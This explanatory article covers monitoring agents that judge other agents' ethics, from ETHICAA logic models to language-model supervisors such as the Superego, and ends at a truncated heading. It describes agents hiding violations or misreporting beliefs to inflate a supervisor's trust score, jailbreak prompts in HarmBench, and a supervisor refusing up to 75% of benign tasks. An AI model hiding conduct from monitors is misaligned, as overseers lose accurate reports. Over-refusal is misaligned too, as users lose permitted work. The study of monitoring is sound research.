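# Supervising ethical agents with monitoring agents

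## What it means for one agent to supervise another's ethics

In ethical supervision, one agent watches what another does, judges that conduct by an ethical standard, and corrects or reports it when it breaks the standard. In artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that perceives part of its surroundings, acts on them and pursues goals with some independence. The supervisor and the supervised agent can therefore each be a person, a robot or a piece of software.

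Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015), in *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, describe a software agent that monitors a patient with diabetes. It reports the patient's diet and state of health to a remote physician, who can give advice. One day the patient wants to eat some sweets, for once, and tells the agent. The agent can report this to the physician, lie on the patient's behalf, or lie to the physician but warn the patient. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), who later modelled the case formally in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, also count silence towards the physician as a lie, by omission. Belloni and colleagues see a conflict between the patient's dignity, by which they mean the right to behave as one wants, and the purpose for which the designers built the agent.

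The monitoring agent is the supervisor here, and the patient is the supervised agent. The monitor's principal, meaning the person or institution it acts for and answers to, is hard to identify, because the physician receives the reports but the arrangement exists for the patient's health. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) asks whom autonomous agents in general work for, and notes that the patient may not agree to having every action monitored. It also notes that somebody contracted for the monitor to watch over the patient's health, so an agent that keeps quiet breaks a commitment and becomes responsible for any harm that follows. The paper leaves open whether a machine can bear that responsibility, or who bears it instead.

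Benevolent monitoring means watching a person for that person's own good. It is a special case, because a supervisor more often protects third parties from the agent it watches.

### Values, rules, principles and norms

A moral value is something that an action can promote or betray, such as honesty, privacy or health. Not every human value is a moral one. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz lists power among people's basic values, but Boissier and colleagues don't count it as a moral value. They limit moral values to those about right and wrong conduct, harms, duties and rights.

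A moral rule, such as "lying is bad", states that an action or value is good or bad in a given situation. Moral rules often conflict. An ethical principle is a test that combines these rules with the agent's desires and abilities to determine whether an action is right. Boissier and colleagues give the example of a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. The act is bad under the rule against stealing, but some philosophers would judge it acceptable all things considered. Kant's categorical imperative and Aquinas's doctrine of double effect are ethical principles. When a principle cannot rank two options, the agent faces a dilemma.

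A norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission that applies in a stated situation. "The monitor must tell the physician what the patient eats" is a norm, and so is "drive on the right", which has no moral content of its own. An ethical agent represents values or rules and uses them to choose what to do, so a thermostat is not an ethical agent even if it never hurts anyone.

In the diabetes case, the values at stake are the patient's health, the patient's autonomy and honesty towards the physician. The monitor has a reporting norm but does not yet have a principle that ranks these values for a single portion of sweets. A principle based only on consequences may well rank them differently from one based only on duties.

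### How ethical supervision differs from other checks

Much monitoring has nothing to do with ethics. In their 2015 roadmap, Boissier and colleagues mention flight software that tracks a spacecraft's health data, detects when performance deteriorates and acts without help from the ground. Such software checks whether a system works. An ethical supervisor has to check whether an agent acts rightly, because an agent can do its task perfectly and still do wrong. For example, a scheduling assistant might find a meeting slot by giving away its user's secret. If it kept the secret and therefore found no slot, it would fail at its task without any ethical fault. Boissier and colleagues also distinguish ethics from law, because a law can itself be unethical, and give the Vichy government's statutes on Jews as an example.

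Supervision also differs from an agent's reasoning about its own acts in the information available. Both can use the same procedure, since Boissier and colleagues define judgment as the faculty of picking out the most satisfying option in a situation, given a set of ethical principles, "for ourselves or someone else". But an agent has access to its own goals and beliefs, while an observer usually has only outward behaviour, so a supervisor that judges intentions has to infer them. Boissier and colleagues warn that the internal and external descriptions need not match, because an observer may credit an agent with reasoning when a simple automaton produces the behaviour.

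Designers can also try to prove mathematically, before an agent runs, that its behaviour will always satisfy a given rule. The 2017 report covers both this offline approach and online detection, which looks for infringements while the agent runs. Online detection is attractive because an attempted proof can be inconclusive. If the designers write the rules in first-order logic, which is expressive enough for the purpose, an automatic prover may fail to find a proof. Boissier and colleagues point out that nobody can then determine automatically whether the agent breaks the rule or the prover was just unable to prove that it complies. Online detection can catch a violation that no proof excluded, but only once the agent has begun to act or has at least proposed an action.

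### Why an ethical agent may still need a supervisor

An agent that reasons about values may still need an outside check, because it can go wrong even when it applies its own ethics without error.

An ethical agent may misjudge a situation because its designers cannot guarantee that its model of the world is complete and accurate. According to Boissier and colleagues, some situations therefore lie outside the model altogether. For example, artificial perception has trouble telling soldiers from civilians on a battlefield, or assessing how much a patient suffers. Other situations look the same in the model although an observer would tell them apart. Their example is a trading agent that combines financial gain and the ethical quality of products into a single number. Two trades with the same score may differ greatly in what they finance, which the agent cannot notice but a supervisor that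 evaluates product quality separately can.

Missing information can also cause conflict between agents. The roadmap gives an example from Pizziol's taxonomy of conflicts. Two agents control an aircraft's height and both aim for 5,000 feet, but one estimates the current altitude at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000, so one will descend and the other will climb. The conflict comes from their estimates rather than their goals, and a better altimeter would resolve it.

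Better instruments can't resolve a difference in values or goals. In a companion example, both agents agree that the aircraft is at 4,000 feet, but one wants to climb to 6,000 and the other to descend to 2,000. Boissier and colleagues expect such differences in any open system, where agents from different designers enter and leave, each with its own preferences and principles. An agent can follow its ethics faithfully and still act in a way that the people around it reject.

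Designers also build artificial agents to satisfy the goals of users or operators, and those goals can conflict with moral duties. The roadmap describes software on a health-insurance card that must decide which physicians may read the owner's record. A physician who works for the owner's employer or insurer should not have access, except perhaps in an emergency, and somebody has to define what an emergency is. Boissier and colleagues conclude that nobody can design an agent that acts from moral duty alone, free of its principal's interests. They settle for an agent they call ethically competent, which weighs values against the interests of its line of business and can justify the result, so that another agent can judge it.

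The supervisor is not necessarily the better judge, because it too has an incomplete model, a principal, and values that somebody chose for it. If it relies on the same sensors and the same ranking of values as the agent it watches, it will mostly repeat that agent's mistakes. The argument for separating the two holds only where they differ in what they know or whom they serve. Some of their disagreements will then be the supervisor's error, including false alarms, in which it flags an acceptable action as a violation.

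### The ETHICAA project and its four cases

Much of this vocabulary comes from ETHICAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents), a project funded by the French National Research Agency. Its team brought together computer scientists in Caen, Saint-Étienne and Paris, along with the aerospace laboratory ONERA, the management school of the Institut Mines-Télécom and the firm Ardans. Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2014) set out the project's aim in *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents*, presented at a conference in Paris that June. They wanted to define what an autonomous entity should be if it is to manage ethical conflicts.

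Some earlier researchers had hard-wired ethical rules into machines, but the team thought machines could rarely tell when such a rule applied. Others had let agents reason about ethics, usually with a single notion such as norms, rights or consequences. A third group had built tools that explain dilemmas to people and leave them to resolve the conflict. The team found no proposal for systems in which several autonomous agents interact, so it planned a framework that would represent several ethical principles at once, detect conflicts among them and combine them to manage those conflicts.

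The 2014 paper also proposed ways to measure success: the share of known conflicts the system detects, how far it strays from its goal after managing a conflict and which principles it breaks on the way, and how well human experts rate its explanations. The first is close to a detection rate for a supervisor. It requires someone to have already decided what counts as a conflict, and it does not penalise false alarms.

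By May 2015 the project's roadmap had a fuller list of the abilities an ethical agent would need. The agent should be able to represent its own ethics and justify its decisions. It should also be able to represent another agent's ethics, verify that the other agent's behaviour follows that ethics, and judge the ethics itself by comparison. Verifying and judging are separate tasks because an agent can follow bad values consistently or fail to follow good ones.

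Four case studies, which Belloni and colleagues presented in January 2015, served to gather requirements for the framework.

In the case of the responsible vehicle, an autonomous car is driving on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic when another car suddenly charges at it. Changing lanes may avoid that car but cause a different accident. If the vehicle stays in its lane, the other driver is at fault. If it changes lanes, the vehicle or the people accountable for it could be at fault.

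The conflicting unmanned aircraft has a failure and must crash on either an outpost where the operator's relatives are or a small village. The operator may choose the site, leave the choice to the aircraft, or overrule its choice. A shorter version replaces the crash with an unethical order, such as firing on a group that includes civilians.

The lying personal assistant arranges meetings for its user by negotiating with other people's assistants. The user is unavailable at a certain time and is willing to tell one colleague why, but not the other. All three must agree on a slot, so the assistant has to weigh the group's agreement against its user's privacy, and may have to lie.

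The benevolent monitoring agent is the diabetes monitor. In a more general version, also in the 2014 paper, a medical system detects a patient's risky behaviour, the patient asks for privacy, and the system must decide whether to warn the physician.

These cases are thought experiments, not reports of incidents or measurements, and they involve supervision to different degrees. Only the diabetes case has an agent whose whole task is to watch another. In the aircraft case, the human operator and the machine each have reason to check the other, while the car has no supervisor. According to the team's analysis, in all the cases a human could lose some autonomy, several agents act without central control, and questions of responsibility arise.

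### Where ethical conflicts arise and how an agent can respond

Belloni and colleagues sort ethical conflicts by where they arise:

- within one agent, for example when its ethical rules are inconsistent;
- between an agent and the ethical principles of the system it belongs to, as when its own welfare competes with the common welfare;
- between an agent and a human operator or user who disagree about a decision;
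- among several agents, humans included, for example when people's goals conflict.

One situation can fall under several of these headings. The diabetes monitor has an internal conflict between honesty and respect for the patient's wishes. It may also conflict with the patient, who wants to be left alone, and the patient's goal conflicts with the physician's.

The project's definition of an ethical conflict changed over time. The 2015 roadmap required that a conflict involve several autonomous agents and that at least one human being might lose privacy or dignity. Two years later, Boissier and colleagues gave an informal definition that suits supervision better, under which a conflict exists when an agent does not enforce a rule that another agent or an observer considers a moral rule that must be enforced. This definition covers harms other than lost privacy and dignity. It also makes conflict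 depend on who is observing, so adding a supervisor with stricter rules creates new conflicts even if the supervised agent behaves as before.

The team lists several ways to manage a conflict. An agent can delay the decision, delegate it to another agent, give up some of its goals, or look for new data that might remove the conflict. When several agents are involved, one may take over the others' authority, meaning the power to decide which action is carried out when they disagree. The diabetes monitor could wait, or check the patient's blood sugar before doing anything else. It could escalate the decision to the physician, but it would then have to disclose what the patient may want kept private. It can hardly take over authority, because it only sends reports and cannot stop the patient from eating.

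The list is not ranked, and Belloni and colleagues hold that there is no right way to manage such conflicts. When a decision must be made, they ask only that it be based on the arguments and values at stake. This gives a designer little guidance. Delay may be harmless when an agent is deciding about a portion of sweets, but it doesn't help a car that is about to be hit.

Anyone who builds a supervisor has to answer three questions. The first is what standard it should judge by, given that the supervised agent, the principal and the supervisor may each hold different values. The second is whether it should respond to a fault with a warning, a report, a correction or a block. The third is whose decision stands when the supervised agent has its own ethical reasons and does not accept the judgment.

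## How a supervisor judges conduct with explicit values and rules

A supervisor needs a verdict on an action before it can decide whether to warn, report or block. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016), part of the ETHICAA project, describes a procedure for reaching one. An agent can use the procedure to choose its own actions and to judge another agent's. The values, rules and principles are separate entries in the agent's knowledge base, so a person can read them and the agent can replace its own entries with somebody else's.

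Earlier designs made such a replacement difficult. A program with hard-wired rules contains no general statement of its ethics, so nobody can measure how far its ethics differ from another program's. Rules derived from a large set of experts' verdicts may be too narrow or too broad.

### The ethical judgement process

The procedure assumes a belief-desire-intention architecture. This is a common design for software agents, in which the program stores what it takes to be true (beliefs), what it is trying to achieve (desires) and what it has decided to do (intentions). Cointe and colleagues write the ethical judgement process as

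EJP = (AP, EP, GP, RP, O)

where AP, EP, GP and RP are processes that run in turn. O is an ontology, meaning a vocabulary that all the agents share. It lists the moral values, such as honesty and generosity, and the grades an action can receive, such as moral, amoral and immoral.

- The awareness process (AP) takes in the state of the world and puts out the agent's beliefs, B, and its desires, D.
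- The evaluation process (EP) takes in B, D and a list of known actions, A, each stored with its conditions and consequences. It puts out the desirable actions, Ad, which satisfy a desire, and the feasible actions, Ac, whose conditions hold at the moment.
- The goodness process (GP) takes in the beliefs, desires and actions, and applies the agent's knowledge of values and its moral rules. It puts out the moral actions, Am.
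- The rightness process (RP) takes in Ad, Ac and Am and applies the agent's ethical principles in order of preference. It puts out the rightful actions, Ar.

One of the two kinds of entry that the goodness process relies on is the value support, which links a value to an action in a situation. For example, giving something to another agent supports generosity if the giver believes that the other agent is poor. One value can have several supports. An agent supports honesty by avoiding statements that contradict its own beliefs, and also by telling others what it believes when they believe something else. The second support rules out lying by omission.

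A moral rule grades an action or a value. "Killing a human is immoral" grades an action, while "being honest with a liar is quite good" grades a value in a particular situation. A designer can use these two forms to write general rules about virtues, detailed duties like those in professional codes, or rules about consequences. An action can count as moral even if the agent does not want to do it or cannot do it, so Am may contain actions that are in neither Ad nor Ac.

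In the rightness process, each ethical principle is a function that returns true or false for each action. Principles can disagree, so the agent ranks them. It compares actions by the most preferred principle and uses the next one only to break ties. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

### The host and the killer

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the process with a case adapted from Benjamin Constant, who used it against Kant's categorical imperative. A man hides in a host's house to escape a killer. The killer asks the host where the man is, and threatens to kill the host if he does not cooperate.

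The awareness process gives the host a true belief about where his guest is and a desire to avoid trouble with the killer. The evaluation process finds three feasible actions: telling the truth, lying and refusing to answer. Only telling the truth satisfies the desire. The host has two moral rules, "prevent murders" and "don't lie", and each action satisfies at least one of them. He also knows three ethical principles:

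- P1: if an action is possible and at least one moral rule or desire motivates it, do it.
- P2: if at least one moral rule forbids an action, avoid it.
- P3: follow the doctrine of double effect. It allows an act with a bad side effect if the act itself is good or neutral, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the reason for accepting the bad effect is serious enough.

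| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | passes | fails | passes |
| Lie | passes | fails | fails |
| Refuse to answer | passes | passes | passes |

The host prefers P3 to P2 and P2 to P1. He rules out lying because it fails P3. Both telling the truth and refusing pass P3, so he compares them by P2. Telling the truth fails P2 because it breaks the rule about preventing murders, so he refuses. If he applied only P3 and had no rule for breaking ties, he would face a dilemma between telling the truth and refusing.

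Refusing passes every test in the table, so it would win under any ranking of the principles. If refusal were impossible and the other verdicts stayed the same, both remaining actions would pass P1 and fail P2, and only telling the truth would pass P3. The host would then, under this process, have to give up his guest, which is the conclusion Constant's example was meant to make look absurd.

The problem is that Cointe and colleagues enter the verdicts for P3 in the table without deriving them. Somebody has to decide whether the killer's threat to the host is a serious enough reason to betray the guest, and people would disagree. Boissier and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the ethical principles were still abstract functions that somebody had to fill in. The process makes it easy to trace how a verdict follows from the entries, but it does not ensure that the entries are sound.

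### Judging another agent's action

To judge another agent, a supervisor runs the process and checks whether the observed action is among the results. If it is in Ar, it is rightful, and if it is in Am, it is moral. The verdict depends on whose beliefs, moral rules and principles the supervisor feeds into the process, and Cointe and colleagues distinguish three cases by how much the supervisor knows:

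- In a blind judgement the supervisor knows only what the other agent did. It uses its own beliefs, desires, moral rules and principles.
- In a partially informed judgement it knows some of what the other agent believes or values, and substitutes that for its own.
- In a fully informed judgement it substitutes everything and reproduces the other agent's whole reasoning.

The demonstration is a small program about Robin Hood, written in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which the programmer states facts and rules and a solver finds sets of conclusions consistent with them. The agents can give, steal, tax, court or wait. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor agent. He wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich, and he considers generosity towards the poor moral.

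Robin's favourite principle accepts only actions that are possible, moral and desired, and none of his actions meets all three conditions. His next principle accepts actions that are possible, moral and not undesired, which only giving to Paul satisfies. If nobody were poor, his best remaining actions would be courting Marian and stealing from Prince John or from Peter, because he wants to do them and none of his rules makes them immoral.

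Little John gives something to Peter. Robin first judges him blindly, using only his own beliefs and morals. A gift to Peter is not one of Robin's rightful actions, so he calls Little John unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin judges the gift again using Little John's beliefs but his own morals, he finds it ethical, because the two agents agree about generosity and disagree only about who needs it.

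The blind verdict is also harsh because the program labels an act unethical whenever it differs from the one Robin would have chosen. Under the moral rules that Cointe and colleagues list for Robin, a gift to Peter is not immoral, only less good than the best available action. A supervisor that used this test would also flag Little John for standing still, and would raise many false alarms. It would do better to flag only actions that are immoral under a moral rule and treat the rest as acceptable.

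A moral disagreement remains even after the supervisor learns the facts. Boissier and colleagues extend the example with Friar Tuck, who holds that all stealing is immoral, while Little John objects only to stealing from the poor. Suppose Little John steals from a rich man. Friar Tuck judges the theft immoral, and he still does if he adopts Little John's beliefs, because both know that the victim is rich. If he adopts Little John's moral rules, no rule condemns the theft.

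The comparison works better in one direction than the other. Friar Tuck never steals, so he never breaks Little John's narrower rule, and Little John could watch him for years without learning that the friar's rule is stricter. An observer can tell from behaviour that two agents' rules differ, but may be unable to work out what the rules are.

Cointe and colleagues also describe how a supervisor can judge another agent using only that agent's principles and their ranking. If the supervisor's own ranking leads to the same rightful actions as the other agent's, the two agents reconcile morals and desires in the same way in that situation, even if their moral rules differ. An agent can also use this kind of judgement to estimate how someone else will judge it.

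A supervisor that applies its own ethics can object to another agent's values, but it will also object to agents who know something the supervisor does not. If it applies the supervised agent's ethics instead, it can only verify that the agent follows them. Cointe and colleagues point out that a supervisor can also use the rules attached to a role, as when somebody judges a physician by a code of medical ethics. This seems the most useful choice for a supervisor with a principal, since the rules belong to neither agent and both can know them in advance. The supervisor still needs to know what the physician believes about the case, or it will mistake a difference in information for misconduct.

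### From single verdicts to an image, and from an image to trust

A supervisor that watches an agent for some time can combine its verdicts. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique* ("Cooperation between autonomous agents based on ethics"), presented a way to do this, and they published the model again as Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2020), in *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems*. The supervisor lists everything the agent did over a period, judges each action, and calculates

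image score = (total weight of the conforming actions) / (total weight of all judged actions)

The supervisor translates the score, which lies between 0 and 1, into a word that is its image of the agent. In Boissier and colleagues' implementation, a score below 0.4 gives the image "improper", a score from 0.4 up to 0.6 gives "neutral", and anything higher gives "congruent". When the image reaches a threshold the designer has set, the supervisor adds a belief that it can trust the agent, where trust means a disposition to cooperate with it.

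An agent has one ethical image of another, based on its full set of principles, but it can have several moral images, each based on a group of moral rules. For example, it may trust a trader on environmental questions but distrust it on honesty. The agent can also use these beliefs in its own moral rules. Boissier and colleagues give the example of a rule that it is irresponsible to delegate a task to an agent known for unethical behaviour.

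The weights can reflect how recent an action is or how serious its consequences were. If seven of an agent's ten actions conform and all have equal weight, its score is 0.7 and its image is congruent. If the three violations are the latest actions and count double, the score falls to 7/13, or about 0.54, and the image becomes neutral. Boissier and colleagues associate heavy weights on recent actions with forgiveness, because old faults then count for less. They associate tolerance with keeping the moral threshold low until the supervisor has seen enough of the agent's actions.

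Their own implementation gave every action the same weight, so an agent that does nine harmless things and one terrible thing would score 0.9 and earn the best image. The score can help an agent choose a partner for routine work, but a supervisor that must prevent serious harm cannot rely on it and has to respond to the single terrible act.

#### The simulated asset market

The team tested these ideas on a simulated financial market, where software agents buy and sell shares. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier first used this market in 2016, in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, to see how the judgement process affects an agent's own trades. They ran ten agents per asset that placed random orders to keep the market busy, eight agents that traded only for profit, and two ethical agents. Each started with a random portfolio worth about €500.

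The profit-seeking agents compared the average price over the last 20 minutes with the average over the last 40. They bought when the shorter average was higher and sold otherwise, but reversed this rule when the price moved more than two standard deviations from its 20-minute average. The ethical agents used the same rule to decide which trades were desirable, then applied moral rules about the environment.

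For example, the ethical agents believed that EDF, the French energy company, produced nuclear power. Trading its shares conflicted with promoting renewable energy but agreed with fighting climate change, so it was both immoral and moral. Trading shares in Legrand, an electrical equipment maker with an FSC label for responsible forestry, was moral. None of the agents' three principles allowed an immoral action.

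Cointe and colleagues plotted the portfolio of one ethical agent, which they describe as representative. It never traded EDF. It traded Legrand most often, and turned to other shares when they were desirable and no moral trade was possible. The result confirms that the agents followed their settings, but the settings were crude. The ban on trading also covered selling, so an agent that received EDF shares at the start had to keep them. Cointe and colleagues did not measure how much the ethical rules reduced profit. They left for later work the case where agents judge one another, for example on behalf of an authority that monitors a market.

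The later simulation included that step. It had one market with six assets, random starting portfolios, and agents with various ethics or none. The market announced every completed trade to all the agents, and each updated its images of the traders involved. In the run that Boissier and colleagues describe, three groups of ethical agents had different moral values and rules, and one agent judged all the others, including those that traded at random.

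Agents with the same ethics as the judge kept similar scores throughout. Most other agents' scores moved slowly towards a value that depended on their behaviour. Cointe and colleagues likewise report that the images settled at values consistent with each agent's ethical settings. Neither account compares the scores with an independent opinion of which agents behaved well, so the simulation shows that the calculation is consistent but not that the judgements are right.

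Some agents that had to generate activity in particular assets had scores that stayed at exactly 0 or 1. Boissier and colleagues explain that, from the judge's point of view, these agents could perform either no moral actions or no evil ones. An agent placing random orders in a company that the judge approves of can therefore earn a perfect ethical image without having any values. The score measures whether conduct conforms to a standard, and an agent may conform by accident or because it has no chance to do otherwise.

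An agent's image can also change without any new conduct by the agent. Boissier and colleagues imagine that the Sheriff of Nottingham sees Friar Tuck join Robin's band and revises his judgement of the friar, although he has not seen the friar do anything wrong. A supervisor that judges agents by their group may need to observe them less, but it will treat some blameless agents as suspects.

### Checking customer-service chat against a company's code

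In the asset market, every action is already a labelled event, such as the purchase of a named share, but a supervisor that watches conversations first has to turn sentences into facts. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that does this for online customer service, where the supervised agent may be a chatbot or a human employee. The prototype judges the agent's answers by the company's code of ethics and conduct.

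One software agent copies the answer from the chat window, and another translates it into logical facts. An evaluation agent combines these facts with its stored knowledge and runs an Answer Set Programming solver to reach a verdict. The system displays the verdict with its justification, and a monitoring agent alerts the employee or chatbot if there is a violation. The prototype reports violations after the customer has received the answer. Dyoub and colleagues suggest that a similar component could check answers before they are sent.

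Their main example is a customer who asks about the features of a product. The answer is "ProductX is environmentally friendly", which the translator turns into the fact environmentally_friendly(productX). The knowledge base already lists this claim as a sensitive slogan, meaning one that could manipulate customers. It also contains the following rule, which the system has learned:

an answer is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan and nothing establishes that it is relevant.

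The system has no information about relevance, so it assumes that the slogan is irrelevant and classifies the answer as unethical. If someone adds that the slogan is relevant, the system withdraws the verdict. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning, because a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. It suits ethical judgement, where an excuse or exception often appears later.

However, the default makes false alarms likely. A customer who asks about a product's features may well want to know that it is environmentally friendly, but the system will flag that answer until somebody records that it is relevant. In a real shop, a person would have to do this for a great many claims.

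Dyoub and colleagues wanted the system to learn rules because company codes are too abstract to apply directly. A code may require honesty or confidentiality, but what these words mean depends on the situation, and experts could hardly write detailed rules for every situation. The system starts with the parts of the code that give a clear decision. When no rule covers a case, the solver returns no verdict and the evaluation agent refers the case to a human expert, who labels it as ethical or unethical and supplies the information that the learning program needs. The program uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a general logical rule to explain labelled examples. The system then adds the new rule to its knowledge base and judges the case again.

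This way, the expert doesn't have to write the rule, and people can still read it. But it has the same difficulty that Cointe and colleagues raised about learning from cases, because a rule can fit the examples and still be too broad. For example, the slogan rule covers every claim on the list of sensitive slogans, including true claims that customers want to hear.

Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype on only "a very small set of examples" and give no error rates. A shortage of examples limited the testing, partly because privacy makes real cases hard to obtain, and they put a web application online to collect descriptions of unethical scenarios. Their translator handles only simple sentences, and someone has to specify by hand what form the learned rules may take. The work shows that the parts can run together on an example, but not how often such a supervisor would judge real conversations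 correctly.

### Hidden intentions, unseen actions and unwritten values

A supervisor's verdict should often depend on why an agent acted. In their 2017 report, Boissier and colleagues describe Malle and colleagues' psychological model of blame, which starts when somebody notices that a norm has been broken. People then ask whether the agent caused the violation, whether it did so intentionally, and why. They blame the agent more if its reasons were selfish or vengeful, and less if it acted in self-defence or for a greater good.

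Boissier and colleagues state that the image model evaluates only whether behaviour conforms to an ethics and does not reason about intentions. It also cannot explain why an act failed to conform. The two agents might have different principles, moral rules or beliefs about the situation. If the supervisor knew the other agent's beliefs and morals, it could substitute them for its own one at a time and see which change alters the verdict, as Robin did with Little John's beliefs about Peter.

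But the supervisor has to obtain this information, and Cointe and colleagues set aside how agents share it. An agent that wants to avoid blame has a reason to misreport what it believed. Little John, for example, could say he thought Peter was poor even if he didn't. Principles that refer to intention are especially hard to apply. The doctrine of double effect depends on which effect the agent intended, and a supervisor that judges blindly can only substitute its own desires for the other agent's.

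Unseen actions can also distort the verdict. Every trade in the simulated market was announced, so the image scores rested on complete records, which few supervisors have. If a supervisor misses good and bad actions equally often, the score stays roughly the same on average, but it rises when agents hide their violations. Suppose five of an agent's ten actions are violations, so its score is 0.5 and its image is neutral. If it hides two of the violations, the supervisor sees five conforming actions out of eight, the score rises to 0.625, and the image becomes congruent.

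Missed events can also cause false alarms when a norm depends on the order of events. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) describes monitors that compare a sequence of events with a formal description of what an agent may do in each state. For example, a norm might allow a medical agent to share a patient's record only after the patient consents. A monitor that misses the consent will report a violation when the agent properly shares the record. If the patient later withdraws consent and the monitor misses the withdrawal, it will overlook a real violation when the agent shares the record after that.

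A supervisor with few observations of an agent can ask other agents for their images of it, which Boissier and colleagues discuss as reputation. This gives the supervisor more information, but each image reflects the ethics of the agent that formed it. For example, a supervisor that treats Friar Tuck's low opinion of Little John as evidence may unintentionally adopt Tuck's ban on all theft.

Omissions are even harder to judge, because Boissier and colleagues define behaviour as the set of actions an agent has performed. If the diabetes monitor says nothing to the physician, its silence isn't in that set, even though it may be a lie by omission. A designer can include silence as an action, as Cointe and colleagues did with the host's refusal to answer, but must know in advance which silences matter.

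People have to write all these entries. In the market simulations, the designers took values from published material on ethical investment and decided that nuclear power counts against EDF. In the chat system, they decided which slogans are sensitive. Costantini reports the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest obstacle to using monitors that run alongside a working system, and notes that such checks cover only behaviour that a designer has explicitly specified. Supervisors built on language models can read rules in ordinary language, so people don't have to translate the rules into logic, but they still have to choose them.

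The written entries are also coarse. Cointe and colleagues concede that their model has no degrees of desire or rightfulness, and they simplify it further by judging single actions instead of long courses of conduct. A supervisor that uses the model can judge two acts wrong but can't tell how wrong each one is. A designer who wants it to warn about small faults and block only grave ones would have to add a scale of seriousness and choose the numbers on it. Other work in ETHICAA uses formal argumentation, which weighs reasons for and against an action.

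## Language models that supervise by a written code

A language model can apply a company's code of ethics without anyone translating the code into logic. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives, and people can instruct it in ordinary language. To use one as a supervisor, a designer gives it the written code, a description of the supervised agent's task, and the plan, message or action to judge. The model writes a verdict from a fixed list, such as "allow" or "block", with reasons. Ordinary software then reads the verdict and allows or blocks the action.

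A language model supervisor covers more cases than a set of formal rules. The chat system of Dyoub and colleagues flagged "ProductX is environmentally friendly" because nobody had recorded that the claim was relevant. A language model given the whole conversation can infer the claim's relevance from the customer's question about the product's features. It can also apply a rule against manipulation to a sentence that no designer foresaw. The standard is also easier to revise, because that only requires editing the text.

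A designer who uses a language model instead of a logic solver gives up the guarantee that the same case will always get the same verdict. Given the same facts and rules, a logic solver reaches the same conclusions every time. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and usually draws one at random, so two runs on the same case can end differently. Designers can largely suppress this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) ran a model twice on 1,000 messages at this setting, on the same machine, and all its verdicts matched. Even a repeatable verdict, however, can depend on how the case is worded.

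A logic program's justification is the chain of rules that produced the verdict, whereas a language model's explanation is further text from the same model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) warn in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that this explanation may only rationalise the verdict. An auditor can check whether the stated reasons are good, but can't tell from them what produced the decision.

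### Checking plans against personal constitutions

Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, built a supervisor that checks an agent's plans before the agent carries them out. They call it the Superego agent, after Freud's term for the moral overseer in the mind. The user chooses one or more "constitutions", written codes for matters such as a vegan diet, Jewish dietary law or material suitable for schoolchildren, and sets how strictly each one applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). A universal ethical floor, a set of baseline rules against overtly harmful, unethical or illegal output, applies whatever the user chooses.

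The Superego compares each plan with the floor and the chosen constitutions. It can allow the plan, block it, change it or suggest a change. If the rules conflict or the case is unclear, it can ask the user to decide. For example, if a shopping assistant serves someone with a severe nut allergy and the allergy constitution is set to 5, the Superego should block the purchase of anything that contains nuts. A dislike of aubergines, set to 1 or 2, should only influence the assistant's choice.

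Watson and colleagues planned experiments on cases like the allergy, but they report test results only for two collections of harmful requests, which they ran with the ethical floor alone. These results therefore don't measure how well the Superego applies personal constitutions or the five levels.

The first collection, part of the HarmBench benchmark, contains prompts that people wrote to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A separate classifier decided whether each answer was harmful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 9.1% of the prompts without a supervisor and 2.1% with one. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share fell from about 0.7% to one in 4,000.

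The second benchmark, AgentHarm, asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. It also contains benign tasks, which reveal false alarms. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the supervised agent, the results were as follows:

| Setting | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 72.0% | about 2.3% |
| Superego, early version | 100% | about 52.3% |
| Superego, after revisions | 96.6% | 2.27% |

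With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the early version of the Superego refused 99.4% of the harmful tasks, but it also refused about 75% of the benign ones at first and about 50% after some tuning. A supervisor that blocked everything would refuse 100% of harmful tasks, so the refusal rate on harmful tasks is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate.

Watson and colleagues reached the final figures for Claude Sonnet 4 by making two main revisions to the code. They told the Superego to judge whether an action should happen and to stop guessing whether the supervised agent could do it. They also told it to assume that users are allowed to use the accounts they have access to, and that automating an account is not in itself spam. This shows how easily people can correct a written code. Watson and colleagues wrote no rules for particular test prompts, but they revised the code after studying refusals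 on this benchmark and then measured the result on the same benchmark, so the false-alarm rate on new requests may well be higher.

The labels were also open to dispute. Before the last revisions, Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 refusals of tasks labelled benign and judged 11 appropriate, 3 debatable and 5 mistaken. For example, they thought the Superego was right to refuse a request to use gift cards in a way that looked like fraud.

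After the revisions, the Superego still let through 6 of 176 harmful tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to search a doctor's emails for people who wanted illegitimate prescriptions and to confirm the paid ones by email. The Superego misinterpreted this as fraud prevention, possibly because it had no information about the agent's tool for sending emails. A supervisor that reads an agent's plan without information about the agent's tools can miss what the plan would do.

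#### The poem instruction

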